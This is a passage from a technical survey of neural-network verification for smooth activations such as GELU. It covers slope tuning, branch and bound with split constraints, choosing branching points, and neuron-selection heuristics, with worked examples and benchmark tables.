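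Tuning itself added little on GELU and Swish. With GELU, it let SLiR verify three more images on MNIST and one more on CIFAR10, but with Swish it added none on either dataset. LinSyn and SOL, which don't tune their lines, verified within three images of tuned SLiR's total in every comparison, and SOL verified one more than SLiR with Swish on CIFAR10. With only 100 images per network, a difference of one or two is weak evidence that one method is better. The toy neuron shows that the smallest-area line can be far from the best one, but in these networks it was usually good enough.

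Tuning helped more with other activations. On MNIST, it raised the number of images SLiR verified from 23 to 32 with LogLog, and from 18 to 25 with AtanSq, $\arctan(x)^2 - x$. The gains from tuning were smaller on CIFAR10, and Kern and colleagues suggest that the pre-activation intervals there were narrower, leaving less room to vary the slopes. The paper's headline figure of 7.8 times as many verified properties matches the result for another activation, LiSHT, $x\tanh(x)$, where SLiR verified 86 images and the example-guided tool verified 11.

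### What each part contributes and costs

Kern and colleagues removed parts of SLiR one at a time and repeated the MNIST tests. The table shows the instances verified after tuning.

| Version of SLiR | GELU | Swish | Mish | LogLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75 | 76 | 66 | 32 |
| Standard Piyavskii method | 74 | 76 | 64 | 31 |
| Slopes limited only by the range of $f'$ | 74 | 76 | 64 | 25 |
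| Slopes tuned directly, without the sigmoid | 74 | 76 | 64 | 24 |

For GELU, Swish and Mish, no single part accounts for more than two verified images. The limits from the convex hull and the sigmoid formula matter more for LogLog, which has narrow ranges of useful slopes. Computing the hull increased the running time of the GELU test from 3,389 to 5,095 seconds and led to one more verified image. The Piyavskii improvements narrowed the average output bounds, but seldom by enough to change whether a property was proved.

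The next table gives the total time in seconds for the main comparison, run on four processor cores. LinSyn's times are less reliable because Kern and colleagues had to replace one of its software libraries.

| Method | MNIST GELU | MNIST Swish | MNIST Mish | CIFAR10 GELU | CIFAR10 Swish | CIFAR10 Mish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinSyn | 1,345 | 1,338 | – | 1,803 | 1,747 | – |
| Example-guided | 183 | 115 | 140 | 263 | 182 | 222 |
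| α-CROWN, initial | 6.7 | 9.8 | 45.2 | 13.6 | 14.5 | 451 |
| α-CROWN, tuned | 3,488 | 3,959 | 16,172 | 19,465 | 16,339 | 76,707 |
| SLiR, initial | 647 | 567 | 857 | 466 | 434 | 462 |
| SLiR, tuned | 5,794 | 5,860 | 6,213 | 17,880 | 18,372 | 18,806 |

α-CROWN's initial pass is by far the fastest because it needs no envelopes and no search for starting slopes. On GELU it verified 64 of the MNIST images in under seven seconds, while SLiR needed almost eleven minutes for 72. After tuning the times are closer. SLiR took about 1.7 times as long as α-CROWN on MNIST with GELU and slightly less time on CIFAR10.

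In the Mish experiments, decomposition made verification slower as well as less precise. Tuned α-CROWN ran for more than 21 hours on the CIFAR10 network and verified one image, while SLiR verified 20 in about five hours.

Tuning the slopes for every image is not worth the extra running time. On CIFAR10 with GELU, tuning raised SLiR's running time from 466 to 17,880 seconds and let it verify one more image. A verifier can skip tuning for properties that the initial lines already prove, but this saves less time on CIFAR10, where the initial lines leave most images undecided.

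Many cases remain undecided even after tuning. With GELU, SLiR could not prove robustness for 17 MNIST images and 39 CIFAR10 images that had survived the attack. Some of them may have counterexamples that the attack missed. For the others, better slopes may not be enough, because a straight line cannot stay close to a curve over a wide interval, and tightening the bounds further requires shorter intervals.

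## Splitting a neuron's input interval in branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a neuron's input interval into shorter ones, each of which gives a separate case to verify. A case with a positive lower bound cannot contain a counterexample, so the verifier drops it and keeps splitting the others until none are left. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that several earlier verifiers for ReLU networks are versions of this algorithm.

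A verifier can split a subproblem by dividing either the input region or a neuron's pre-activation interval. Verifiers of image classifiers tend to split neuron intervals, because an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels and halving one pixel's range usually changes the bound very little.

Splitting a ReLU's input interval at zero makes the ReLU linear in both cases, so $n$ ReLUs whose intervals contain zero give at most $2^n$ cases. Once every ReLU is fixed to one side of zero, the network is linear in that case and a solver can find the exact minimum. Bunel and colleagues limit their method to networks with finitely many linear pieces, which excludes sigmoid and tanh and would also exclude GELU. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes case splitting as typical of piecewise linear activations, though it notes successful uses with others.

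### How fast the gap shrinks

Cutting a GELU interval leaves two shorter curved pieces. To see how much tighter their relaxations are, let $c$ be the chord of the activation $f$ on $[l, u]$, let $w = u - l$, and let $M$ be the largest value of $|f''|$ on the interval. The difference $d = f - c$ is zero at both endpoints, and $d'' = f''$ because the chord is straight. Compare it with the parabola

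$$q(x) = \frac{M}{2}\,(x - l)(u - x),$$

which is also zero at both endpoints and has the second derivative $-M$. The function $d - q$ has the second derivative $f'' + M$, which is never negative, so $d - q$ is convex. A convex function that is zero at both ends of an interval is nowhere positive between them, so $d \le q$. The same argument applied to $-d$ gives $-d \le q$. The parabola is highest at the midpoint, and therefore

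$$|f(x) - c(x)| \;\le\; \frac{M w^2}{8}.$$

For GELU, $M$ is at most $0.798$, so the limit is about $0.1\,w^2$. For SiLU, $M$ is at most $0.5$, so the limit is $0.0625\,w^2$. Both functions bend most sharply at zero. For $\text{Swish}_\beta$ with positive $\beta$, $M$ is at most $\beta/2$, so a larger $\beta$ requires narrower pieces for the same limit.

Halving the interval divides this limit by four, but the actual improvement depends on where the curve bends. On $[-1, 1]$, the largest distance between GELU and its chord is $0.341$. Splitting at zero reduces it to $0.0755$ on each side, a factor of 4.5. On $[2, 3]$, where GELU is almost straight, the distance is at most $0.0135$ before any split, so there is little to gain.

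On a convex piece, the tangent with the chord's slope is a valid lower line, and the distance between the two lines is the largest distance between the chord and the curve. If the piece contains an inflection point, the curve may lie partly above the chord and partly below it. Two bounding lines parallel to the chord may then have to be up to $Mw^2/4$ apart. This bound also shrinks fourfold with each halving.

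### Completeness and small margins

A proof only needs a positive lower bound on $h$, so it can succeed even though no finite number of cuts makes GELU linear on every piece. If $h > 0$ everywhere in the closed input box, then by continuity $h$ has a positive minimum $m$ there. The lower bound is therefore positive whenever the relaxation error is less than $m$.

Suppose the verifier cuts every neuron's interval into pieces of width at most $w$. In each case, the lines let each activation's output be wrong by at most a constant times $w^2$. Later layers can amplify these errors, but for a given network the errors change $h$ by at most $Kw^2$ for some constant $K$. Every solution of the relaxed problem still starts from an allowed input, where the true $h$ is at least $m$, so the lower bound is at least $m - Kw^2$. This is positive once the pieces are narrow enough.

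In this sense, branch and bound can prove every true property of a GELU network, assuming exact arithmetic and a bounding method that finds the optimum of the relaxed problem in each case. The argument gives no limit on the number of cases that holds for every margin, whereas a ReLU network with $n$ neurons never needs more than $2^n$ cases.

A toy problem shows the effect of the margin. Let one pre-activation $z$ in $[-1, 1]$ feed two GELU neurons, and let

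$$h = \text{GELU}(z) - \text{GELU}(z) + m,$$

so that $h$ is always exactly $m$. Bound propagation replaces the first GELU with its lower line and the second with its upper line. If the lines are parallel, the bound is $m$ minus the distance between them. With repeated halving, a margin of $0.2$ needs 2 cases, a margin of $0.02$ needs 6, and a margin of $0.002$ needs 16. Each tenfold reduction in the margin multiplies the number of cases by roughly $\sqrt{10}$. With ReLUs in place of the GELUs, two cases are enough for any margin.

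Splitting several neurons multiplies the number of cases to check. If three independent neurons each need 16 pieces, there are 4,096 combinations, while three ReLUs need at most eight. Properties with little margin can therefore be impractical to verify even though a finite proof exists.

If the property is false, splitting cannot prove it, and the verifier has to find a counterexample another way, such as with a PGD attack. If the minimum of $h$ is only slightly below zero, the attack may miss the counterexamples, and the verifier will keep splitting until it times out.

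### The GenBaB loop

GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method of Shi and colleagues, applies this approach to general nonlinear functions. It first tries ordinary bound propagation and starts cutting only if that fails. The first case consists of the pre-activation intervals from the initial attempt. The method then repeats these steps:

1. It takes a case from the pool of unproved cases.
2. It chooses a neuron, by estimating how much each possible cut would improve the bound, and a branching point $p$ inside that neuron's interval $[l, u]$.
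3. It creates two cases, one with the interval $[l, p]$ and one with $[p, u]$, and computes new bounding lines for the neuron in each.
4. It adds the constraint $z \le p$ or $z \ge p$ to the bound computation through a Lagrange multiplier.
5. It computes a lower bound on $h$ in both cases, discards each case with a positive bound and returns the others to the pool.

The proof is complete when the pool is empty. If time runs out first, the smallest bound among the remaining cases is still a sound lower bound on $h$, but it is not high enough to prove the property. GenBaB handles many cases in parallel on a GPU and keeps the rest in main memory.

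Splitting the interval of $z$ tightens the relaxation of every nonlinear function that takes $z$ as an input. For example, when a graph stores SiLU as a sigmoid followed by a multiplication, $z$ enters both operations, so one split tightens both relaxations.

### Adding the split as a constraint

Shortening the interval in step 3 isn't enough, because bound propagation ends by minimizing over the whole input box, which also contains inputs that belong to the other case.

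Suppose that $z = x_1 + x_2$ with both inputs in $[-1, 0.5]$, so that $z$ lies in $[-2, 1]$. The verifier cuts at zero and looks for a lower bound on $\text{GELU}(z)$ in the case $z \ge 0$. On $[0, 1]$ the tangent at $0.5$ gives

$$\text{GELU}(z) \;\ge\; 0.8675\,z - 0.0881 \;=\; 0.8675\,(x_1 + x_2) - 0.0881.$$

The minimum of the right-hand side over the box is $-1.823$, at $x_1 = x_2 = -1$. At that input $z$ is $-2$, so the input isn't part of this case.

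Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, developed a way to include the constraint without a linear programming solver. Since $z \ge 0$ in this case, subtracting $\beta z$ with any $\beta \ge 0$ can only lower the right-hand side, so the inequality remains true:

$$\text{GELU}(z) \;\ge\; (0.8675 - \beta)\,z - 0.0881.$$

Here $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier, not the $\beta$ in Swish. With $\beta = 0.8675$, the input terms cancel and the bound is $-0.0881$, the tangent's lowest value on $[0, 1]$. With $\beta = 0.4$, the bound is about $-1.023$, which is looser but still sound. If the verifier also moves the tangent point to zero and sets $\beta = 0.5$, it gets the exact minimum, 0.

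For a general branching point $p$, the verifier subtracts $\beta(z - p)$ in the case $z \ge p$ and adds it in the case $z \le p$. In a deep network, it includes this term when the backward pass reaches the neuron's layer, then carries it back to the input with the other terms. It uses gradient steps to tune all the multipliers together with the slopes or tangent points. This tuning can stop at any time, and the bound will still be sound.

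The multipliers also let the verifier detect impossible cases. After many cuts, a case's constraints may contradict each other or the input box. For example, if a case requires $z \ge 1.5$ but the box allows only $z \le 1$, then $-\beta(z - 1.5)$ is at least $0.5\,\beta$. The bound rises without limit as $\beta$ grows, so the verifier can discard the case. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these multipliers is complete for ReLU networks. Without the multipliers, bound propagation cannot detect impossible cases, so a complete verifier needs a slower solver to check for them.

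On 100 properties of a CIFAR10 network with ReLUs, their verifier took 226 seconds on average and timed out on 6%. The earlier verifier of Xu and colleagues, which bounded the cases without split constraints, took 695 seconds and timed out on 17%. The constraints are the main difference between the two methods, but the times for the earlier verifier come from its own paper, so different hardware or settings may explain part of the gain.

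### Why the other intervals stay fixed

Cutting one neuron's interval can narrow the intervals of many others, but GenBaB updates only the interval it has cut. Recomputing the others would require a separate backward pass for each hidden layer in every new case, and there can be many cases. In the CIFAR10 test, Wang and colleagues' verifier created more than 500,000 per property on average. Keeping the other intervals fixed also makes it faster to compare possible cuts, because much of the earlier computation remains valid.

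However, the other neurons keep lines that are looser than necessary. If the example above has a second neuron $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, then $z_2$ lies in $[-1.5, 1.5]$ over the whole box, and the upper line for $\text{GELU}(z_2)$ is at $0.650$ when $z_2 = 0$. In the case $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, $z_2$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, and an upper line computed for that interval would be at $0.341$ at the same point. The multiplier removes the inputs with $x_1 + x_2 < 0$ from the final minimum, but it doesn't lower the line at $0.650$. Bounds in later layers can also be looser, because their intervals depend on these lines.

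Wang and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks with fixed intervals, tuned bounds with split constraints can be as tight as those from a linear programming solver, but no tighter. Tuning the intervals too adds many parameters, because each hidden neuron's interval becomes its own optimisation problem.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses the split constraints to shrink the input box, which takes less computation. In the example, $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_2 \le 0.5$ together imply $x_1 \ge -0.5$, and the same reasoning gives $x_2 \ge -0.5$. The box becomes $[-0.5, 0.5]$ in both directions. The verifier has already stored linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the inputs, so it only needs to evaluate them on the smaller box. For $z_2$ this gives $[-1, 1]$ without another backward pass. A simpler version solves for the smallest box under one constraint at a time, and a more thorough version comes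 close to the intervals a linear programming solver would find.

### Choosing the branching point

With a smooth activation, the verifier can cut anywhere in the interval. The midpoint is the simplest choice. For GELU, the minimum and the inflection points also look natural, since the formulas for the output range and the bounding lines change there. Shi and colleagues instead choose the point that minimises the total area between the lines on the two sides:

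$$\int_l^p \bigl(\text{upper}_1(x) - \text{lower}_1(x)\bigr)\,dx \;+\; \int_p^u \bigl(\text{upper}_2(x) - \text{lower}_2(x)\bigr)\,dx.$$

The table compares these choices for GELU on $[-2, 1]$, using the smallest-area lines on each piece. Before the cut, the area is 1.66.

| Branching point | Area on the left | Area on the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection point, −1.414 | 0.002 | 1.090 | 1.09 |
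| Minimum, −0.752 | 0.013 | 0.469 | 0.48 |
| Midpoint, −0.5 | 0.049 | 0.291 | 0.34 |
| Smallest total area, −0.25 | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.29 |
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.075 | 0.35 |

The inflection point is by far the worst place to split. Splitting there simplifies the formulas by separating the concave part of the curve from the convex part, but the curve is almost straight around that point, and the right piece is still 2.4 wide and contains the sharp bend around zero. Splitting at the minimum has the same problem to a lesser degree. The best point, $-0.25$, is between the midpoint and the sharpest part of the bend, and gives two pieces with similar areas.

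For SiLU, the midpoint is nearly optimal on this interval. A cut at $-0.36$ gives the smallest total area, 0.282, and the midpoint gives 0.293. SiLU's curvature varies less over the interval than GELU's, so the exact position of the cut matters less. The position can matter more for other functions, such as the sine on $[-2, 3]$, where Shi and colleagues find the best cut at $1.52$, close to a peak, while the midpoint is $0.5$.

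Area is only a substitute for the bound on the network's output. Suppose the property is hardest to prove at an input where $z = 0$, and the proof depends on the upper line there. A cut at zero gives a larger total area than a cut at $-0.25$, but it makes the upper line exact at $z = 0$, where the other cut leaves it at $0.088$. Searching for the best cut for each property at every step would take time that the verifier could spend on more cases.

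### The lookup table

GenBaB looks up branching points in a table, so it doesn't have to calculate areas during verification. It builds the table before verification by going through all pairs of endpoints between $-5$ and $5$ in steps of $0.01$. For each pair, it tries possible branching points, also in steps of $0.01$, and stores the one with the smallest total area. Building the table takes 82 seconds for a GELU model, and the table can be reused for any number of test inputs.

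The table takes about 4 MB, which matches a grid of $1{,}001 \times 1{,}001$ numbers of four bytes each. Tables for functions of two variables are much larger, because each variable has two endpoints. Even with steps of $0.1$, Shi and colleagues' table for multiplication takes about 800 MB.

During verification, GenBaB uses the entry whose endpoints are closest to the actual interval. If this gives no valid branching point, for example because the interval is too narrow to contain a grid point or lies entirely outside the table's range, GenBaB splits the interval at its midpoint. The choice of branching point matters little in these two cases, because GELU is nearly straight on a very narrow interval and beyond $\pm 5$.

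Swish can use the SiLU table instead of a separate table for each $\beta$. Rescaling SiLU to Swish divides all areas by $\beta^2$ and keeps their order, so the best cut on $[l, u]$ is the best SiLU cut on $[\beta l, \beta u]$, divided by $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ reduces the range of Swish intervals that the table covers.

Splitting at the points given in the table verified 82 of 100 instances on Shi and colleagues' smallest GELU network, up from 74 when splitting at the midpoint.

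### Cutting where the curve turns

A cut at the minimum leaves two monotone pieces that a verifier can invert, an advantage the area doesn't measure. The constraint $\text{GELU}(x) \ge -0.1$ cannot shorten the uncut interval $[-3, 1]$, but after a cut at $-0.752$ it shortens the left piece to $[-3, -1.502]$ and the right piece to $[-0.249, 1]$.

In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) use cuts of this kind to find the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. Each neuron in their networks has a learned polynomial as its activation, which may rise and fall several times. They write the polynomial in Bernstein form, where a list of coefficients controls its shape on an interval. If the coefficients never decrease along the list, the polynomial never falls on that interval, and if they never increase, it never rises. This test can certify a neuron as monotone from the coefficients alone, but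 some monotone polynomials fail it.

When BernBRS cuts a single neuron that has not passed the test, it cuts at the root of the activation's derivative closest to the interval's midpoint. If the neuron has passed, or the interval contains no roots, it cuts at the midpoint. For a curve shaped like GELU on $[-2, 1]$, this rule would choose the minimum at $-0.752$. By the area measure, that cut is about two thirds worse than the one at $-0.25$, but it produces monotone pieces, which BernBRS can use when it works backwards from the target outputs and narrows each certified neuron's pre-activation interval by bisection.

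After the cut, one or both pieces may still fail the test. Albool and Shoukry prove that all pieces pass if the verifier cuts at every point where the derivative changes sign and then divides the intervals between those points finely enough, provided the second derivative is not zero at those points. They also prove that the distance between their parallel lines is at most a constant times the square of the interval's width, so halving the interval reduces the distance about fourfold, as it does for GELU.

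BernBRS recomputes the intervals of all neurons in every case, so each case takes more computation, but there are far fewer cases. In tests on image classifiers, the average number of cases per run was between about 700 and 4,400.

Instead of cutting one neuron, BernBRS can also halve the range of an input or restrict several neurons at once to the middle of their intervals. The restriction helps because a neuron that adds up many inputs rarely gets close to its proved limits. For a first-layer neuron with 1,024 inputs, a central part that covers about 9% of the interval can contain almost all the values that occur, while a cut at the midpoint would leave a much wider interval. BernBRS therefore makes one case in which all the chosen neurons stay in their central parts, and up to two more cases per neuron for the tails.

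Albool and Shoukry compared BernBRS with an older method that uses CROWN's linear bounds and splits only the input box. In 108 runs on image classifiers, the older method never certified any part of the set of inputs that lead to the target. BernBRS certified, on average, 37% to 48% of that set for the widest networks of one type and 2% to 14% for the widest networks of another.

These results give little evidence on whether cutting at the roots of the derivative helps. Training forced all activations in the first type of network to be increasing functions, so their derivatives had no roots. In a separate test on a simulated robot with 17 inputs, 99.6% of the cuts were to those inputs rather than to neurons' input intervals. Albool and Shoukry also did not compare the root rule with plain midpoint cuts.

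## Choosing which neuron to split

A cut that barely raises the output bound does harm, because it replaces one unproved case with two that are almost as hard. The surest way to avoid this would be to try every possible cut, compute the actual bounds for both resulting cases and keep the best one, a method known in integer programming as full strong branching. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) calls it impractical for neural networks because there are too many candidates. With 1,000 GELU neurons, a single decision would take 2,000 bound computations, and a proof can need hundreds of thousands of decisions. ReLU networks have fewer candidates, because a ReLU whose interval lies on one side of zero is already linear, whereas a GELU neuron remains a candidate however often the verifier has cut it.

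Verifiers rank candidate neurons with a branching heuristic, a score that estimates how much splitting each one would improve the bound. A bad score wastes time but can't make a proof unsound, because the two cases always cover the whole interval and the verifier computes valid bounds for both.

### BaBSR and its early stop

Bunel and colleagues developed BaBSR, a heuristic for ReLU networks. It scores every undecided ReLU, and the verifier splits the highest-scoring one at zero. They argue that a rough estimate is enough to make this choice.

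Suppose a ReLU's output enters the current lower bound on $h$ with the coefficient $-a$, where $a > 0$, so that the bound uses the ReLU's upper line. Its pre-activation is $z = w \cdot y + b$, where $y$ is the output of the previous layer. The neuron then contributes

$$-a\,\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l) \;=\; -\frac{au}{u-l}\,(w \cdot y) \;-\; \frac{au}{u-l}\,b \;+\; \frac{aul}{u-l}$$

to the bound. A full computation would carry the term with $y$ back to the network's input. As Shi and colleagues describe it, BaBSR stops at this point, drops that term and works only with the constants. After a split at zero, the constant is $0$ in the case $z \le 0$ and $-ab$ in the case $z \ge 0$. If $b = 0$, the constant rises in both cases by $a$ times $-ul/(u-l)$, the upper line's intercept.

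This is a reasonable shortcut for ReLUs because the intercept measures the error that a split at zero removes. The intercept is the height of the upper line at $z = 0$, where the ReLU has its kink and the line is furthest above it.

With GELU, the constants can be misleading. For a neuron on $[-1, 1]$ whose lower line is in use, the smallest-area lower line is the tangent at zero, $0.5\,z$, with constant 0. After a cut at zero, the smallest-area lower lines are the tangents at $-0.5$ and $0.5$, both with constant $-0.088$. These lines are closer to the curve; at $z = 0.5$, for example, the line rises from $0.25$ to $0.346$, which is GELU's exact value. But judged by the constants alone, the cut makes the bound worse on both sides. The improvement comes from the slope, which changes from $0.5$ to $0.132$ on the left and $0.868$ on the right, and the early stop discards the slopes.

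On an interval such as $[2, 3]$, the constant is even less related to the quality of the relaxation, because it is the line's height at $z = 0$, which is outside the interval.

### Bound propagation with shortcuts

Shi and colleagues designed a heuristic called bound propagation with shortcuts (BBPS), which keeps the linear terms. It estimates the new output bound for each of the two cases in four steps.

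**1. Store each neuron's bounds in terms of the input.** To find the interval of a neuron $z_i$, the initial verification carries linear bounds back to the network's input $x$. BBPS saves the result:

$$\underline{\hat{A}}_i\,x + \underline{\hat{c}}_i \;\le\; z_i \;\le\; \overline{\hat{A}}_i\,x + \overline{\hat{c}}_i \qquad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{C}.$$

The verifier has to compute these lines anyway, so storing them only requires more memory. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 input values, so the two lines take about 6,000 numbers per neuron.

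**2. Recompute the relaxation directly after the cut.** For a candidate neuron $z_j$ with branching point $p$, the verifier finds new bounding lines on $[l, p]$ and on $[p, u]$ for the operations that take $z_j$ as an input. GenBaB leaves all other intervals fixed, so no other relaxation changes. The verifier can start from the stored bound at the output of these operations instead of starting again from $h$. For case $k$ this gives

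$$h(x) \;\ge\; \sum_i A_i^{(k)} z_i + c^{(k)},$$

where the sum covers the neurons in the same layer as $z_j$. Only $A_j^{(k)}$ and $c^{(k)}$ differ from their values before the cut.

**3. Substitute the stored bounds.** Each positive coefficient takes the neuron's stored lower line and each negative one takes the upper line:

$$h(x) \;\ge\; \sum_i \Bigl(A_{i,+}^{(k)}\,\underline{\hat{A}}_i + A_{i,-}^{(k)}\,\overline{\hat{A}}_i\Bigr)x \;+\; \sum_i \Bigl(A_{i,+}^{(k)}\,\underline{\hat{c}}_i + A_{i,-}^{(k)}\,\overline{\hat{c}}_i\Bigr) + c^{(k)}.$$

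The shortcut goes from the neuron's layer to the input in a single step, no matter how many layers lie between them.

**4. Read off the estimate.** The right-hand side is linear in $x$, so its minimum over the input box has the usual closed formula.

If $z_j$ feeds several operations, the verifier adds up their contributions. The same procedure works for any function with a linear relaxation and for any branching point.

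The estimate can be lower than the bound the verifier would get by making the cut, partly because the shortcut bounds each neuron separately. Suppose the bound contains $z_1 - z_2$, and both neurons add the output of the same earlier GELU. In a full backward pass, this GELU cancels before the verifier has to relax it. The shortcut uses the GELU's lower line for $z_1$ and its upper line for $z_2$, so the distance between the lines remains as an error.

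The formula also leaves out the Lagrange multiplier for the new cut. In the earlier example with $z = x_1 + x_2$ on $[-2, 1]$, this lowers the bound for the case $z \ge 0$ from $-0.088$ to $-1.823$, which is below the bound of $-0.353$ from the smallest-area line before the cut. An estimate this low can put a good candidate near the bottom of the ranking. The old bound remains valid in both cases, so a verifier could limit the error by replacing any lower estimate with the old bound.

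### A toy network with two candidates

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, let $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and let

$$h = 4 - 2\,\text{GELU}(z_1) - \text{GELU}(z_2).$$

Both pre-activations lie in $[-2, 2]$. Both GELUs have negative coefficients, so the lower bound on $h$ uses only their upper lines. The upper line on $[-2, 2]$ is the chord $0.5\,z + 0.9545$, and therefore

$$h \;\ge\; 1.1365 - z_1 - 0.5\,z_2 \;=\; 1.1365 - 1.5\,x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 \;\ge\; -0.8635.$$

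The bound is negative, so the verifier has to split one of the neurons. The best branching point by the area measure is zero for both neurons. The new upper lines are the chords $0.0228\,z$ on $[-2, 0]$ and $0.9772\,z$ on $[0, 2]$.

For the case $z_2 \ge 0$, BBPS replaces the line for $z_2$ and substitutes the inputs:

$$h \;\ge\; 4 - (z_1 + 1.9090) - 0.9772\,z_2 \;=\; 2.0910 - 1.9772\,x_1 - 0.0228\,x_2 \;\ge\; 0.0910.$$

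The table gives the results for all four cases and the gain in the constant, which a BaBSR-style score would use.

| Neuron to cut | Gain in the constant | BBPS estimate, z ≤ 0 | BBPS estimate, z ≥ 0 | True bounds after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 1.9090 | 2.0455 | −0.8635 | 2.0455 and −0.8635 |
| $z_2$ | 0.9545 | 0.0910 | 0.0910 | 0.0910 and 0.0910 |

The constants give $z_1$ twice the score of $z_2$ because its GELU has twice the weight. BBPS ranks $z_2$ first if the verifier scores each neuron by its worse case, which makes sense because the verifier has to prove both cases. The true bounds confirm that $z_2$ is the better choice. Splitting $z_2$ proves the property in two cases. Splitting $z_1$ first leaves the bound for $z_1 \ge 0$ unchanged at $-0.8635$, so the verifier then has to split $z_2$ there too, for three cases in total.

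The uncut bound is lowest at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, where $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 0$. The chord touches the curve at 2 but is $0.9545$ above it at 0, so all the error at this input comes from $z_2$. Finding the input where the bound is lowest requires the linear terms, which BaBSR discards.

The estimates equal the true bounds here for two reasons. The pre-activations are linear functions of the input, so the stored lines are exact. The lowest point of the estimate in each case also satisfies that case's constraint, so a multiplier can't raise the bound. Neither is true in general for a deep network, where the estimates are less accurate.

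Shi and colleagues compared BBPS with a version of BaBSR that they extended to general nonlinearities. BBPS verified more instances on most of their networks, including 74 compared with 64 on the smallest GELU network, but slightly fewer on the largest one.

### Why the backup score does not carry over

Discarding the linear terms can make BaBSR choose worse neurons on ReLU networks too. On 1,000 CIFAR10 instances with a small convolutional ReLU network, Shi and colleagues verified 45.6% with BaBSR and 46.0% with BBPS, a difference of only four instances. Recent verifiers usually combine BaBSR with a backup score, based on the intercept of the ReLU's upper line, to rank neurons whose BaBSR scores are extremely small. Shi and colleagues verified 46.2% with either heuristic plus the backup score, and 45.0% with the backup score alone.

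For a ReLU, the intercept of the upper line measures how much looseness a split removes. For GELU, the intercept can be zero or negative even when a split would tighten the relaxation. On $[0, 1]$, the upper line is the chord $0.841\,z$, which has intercept 0 but lies up to $0.0755$ above the curve. Another split would reduce this gap. On $[2, 3]$, the curve is concave, so the upper line is a tangent. The tangent at $2.5$ has an intercept of about $-0.110$, which can't be an amount of looseness because it is negative. The intercept also ignores the lower line, which for GELU is still inexact after a split.

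Shi and colleagues leave a backup score for general nonlinearities to future work. The area that a cut removes would be a natural candidate. The program that builds the table of branching points already computes the areas after each cut, so it could store the largest reduction alongside the branching point.

### Testing a shortlist with real bounds

A verifier can also use a rough score to choose a few candidates and then spend more time on those. Filtered smart branching (FSB), from *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, does this for ReLU networks. It shortlists neurons with a BaBSR-type score, computes actual bounds for both cases of each shortlisted neuron, and splits the one with the best result. FSB is the default heuristic for ReLUs in α,β-CROWN.

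Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, treat FSB as a search that looks one split ahead and extend it to two. For each neuron on the shortlist, the verifier simulates the split, chooses a second neuron in each of the two cases, simulates that split too, and scores the four outcomes. With the 15 candidates they used in α,β-CROWN, one decision takes about 90 bound computations, compared with 30 when looking one split ahead. They therefore used the two-split lookahead only for the first five rounds, where a bad choice affects the whole search, and then switched to FSB.

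Their scores favour splits that help in both cases. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the scores of the two cases and $S_0$ is the immediate score of the split, the total is

$$S_0 + \lambda\,\frac{S^+ S^-}{S^+ + S^- + 1},$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ in the experiments with α,β-CROWN. In Marabou, a verifier based on constraint solving, they instead count how many other ReLUs become linear in each case and combine the two counts with the same fraction. A split that makes five ReLUs linear in each case then scores about 2.3, while one that makes nine linear in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8.

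In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved two more instances than FSB across six image classifiers. On instances that needed branch and bound, the average speedup was between 15% and 24%, depending on the network. The effect in Marabou varied more. Adding lookahead to BaBSR raised the number of solved instances from 30 to 47 on one benchmark, but in two of the twelve comparisons the verifier solved slightly fewer. The simulation also adds a fixed overhead, which outweighs the time saved on easy problems. Lookahead increased the solving time for one easy instance from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, but reduced it for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

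Neither Davis and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested a shortlist on splits of curved activations, though Shi and colleagues mention FSB as a possible inspiration for such work. They ran FSB on networks that mix ReLUs with other nonlinear operations, but it split only the ReLUs. On four small Vision Transformers, it verified as many instances as BBPS restricted to the same neurons. On problems in electricity grid control, FSB verified 18 of the 22 provable instances and BBPS verified 21. BBPS can therefore match or beat a method that computes real bounds, at least when both split only ReLUs.

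For GELU, the verifier could use BBPS to make the shortlist, then compute real bounds, including the multipliers that BBPS leaves out. A score based on bounds would need no change, but the score that counts newly linear neurons would always be zero because a GELU never becomes linear.

### Splitting neurons or splitting the input

All these heuristics compare neurons with one another. To choose between splitting a neuron and halving the range of a network input, a verifier needs a score that applies to both.

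Albool and Shoukry derive one in BernBRS, where the two bounding lines of each activation are parallel. The upper and lower bounds on the output, $U(x)$ and $L(x)$, then have the same coefficients and differ only by a constant:

$$U(x) - L(x) = \sum_j |\Lambda_j|\,\beta_j.$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the vertical distance between the two lines of neuron $j$, and $\Lambda_j$ is the coefficient of that neuron's output in the bound. The gap is the sum over neurons of $\theta_j = |\Lambda_j|\,\beta_j$. A neuron's score is the amount by which halving its interval reduces the gap, which is about $\tfrac34\theta_j$ because halving the interval divides $\beta_j$ by about four.

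For an input $x_i$, let $S_{ji}$ be the share of the width of neuron $j$'s interval that comes from that input. Halving the input's range multiplies the width by about $1 - S_{ji}/2$ and the distance between the lines by about the square of that factor. The input's score adds up the reductions over all neurons:

$$\sum_j \theta_j\left(1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{S_{ji}}{2}\Bigr)^2\right).$$

BernBRS computes the best score of each type and makes the split with the higher one.

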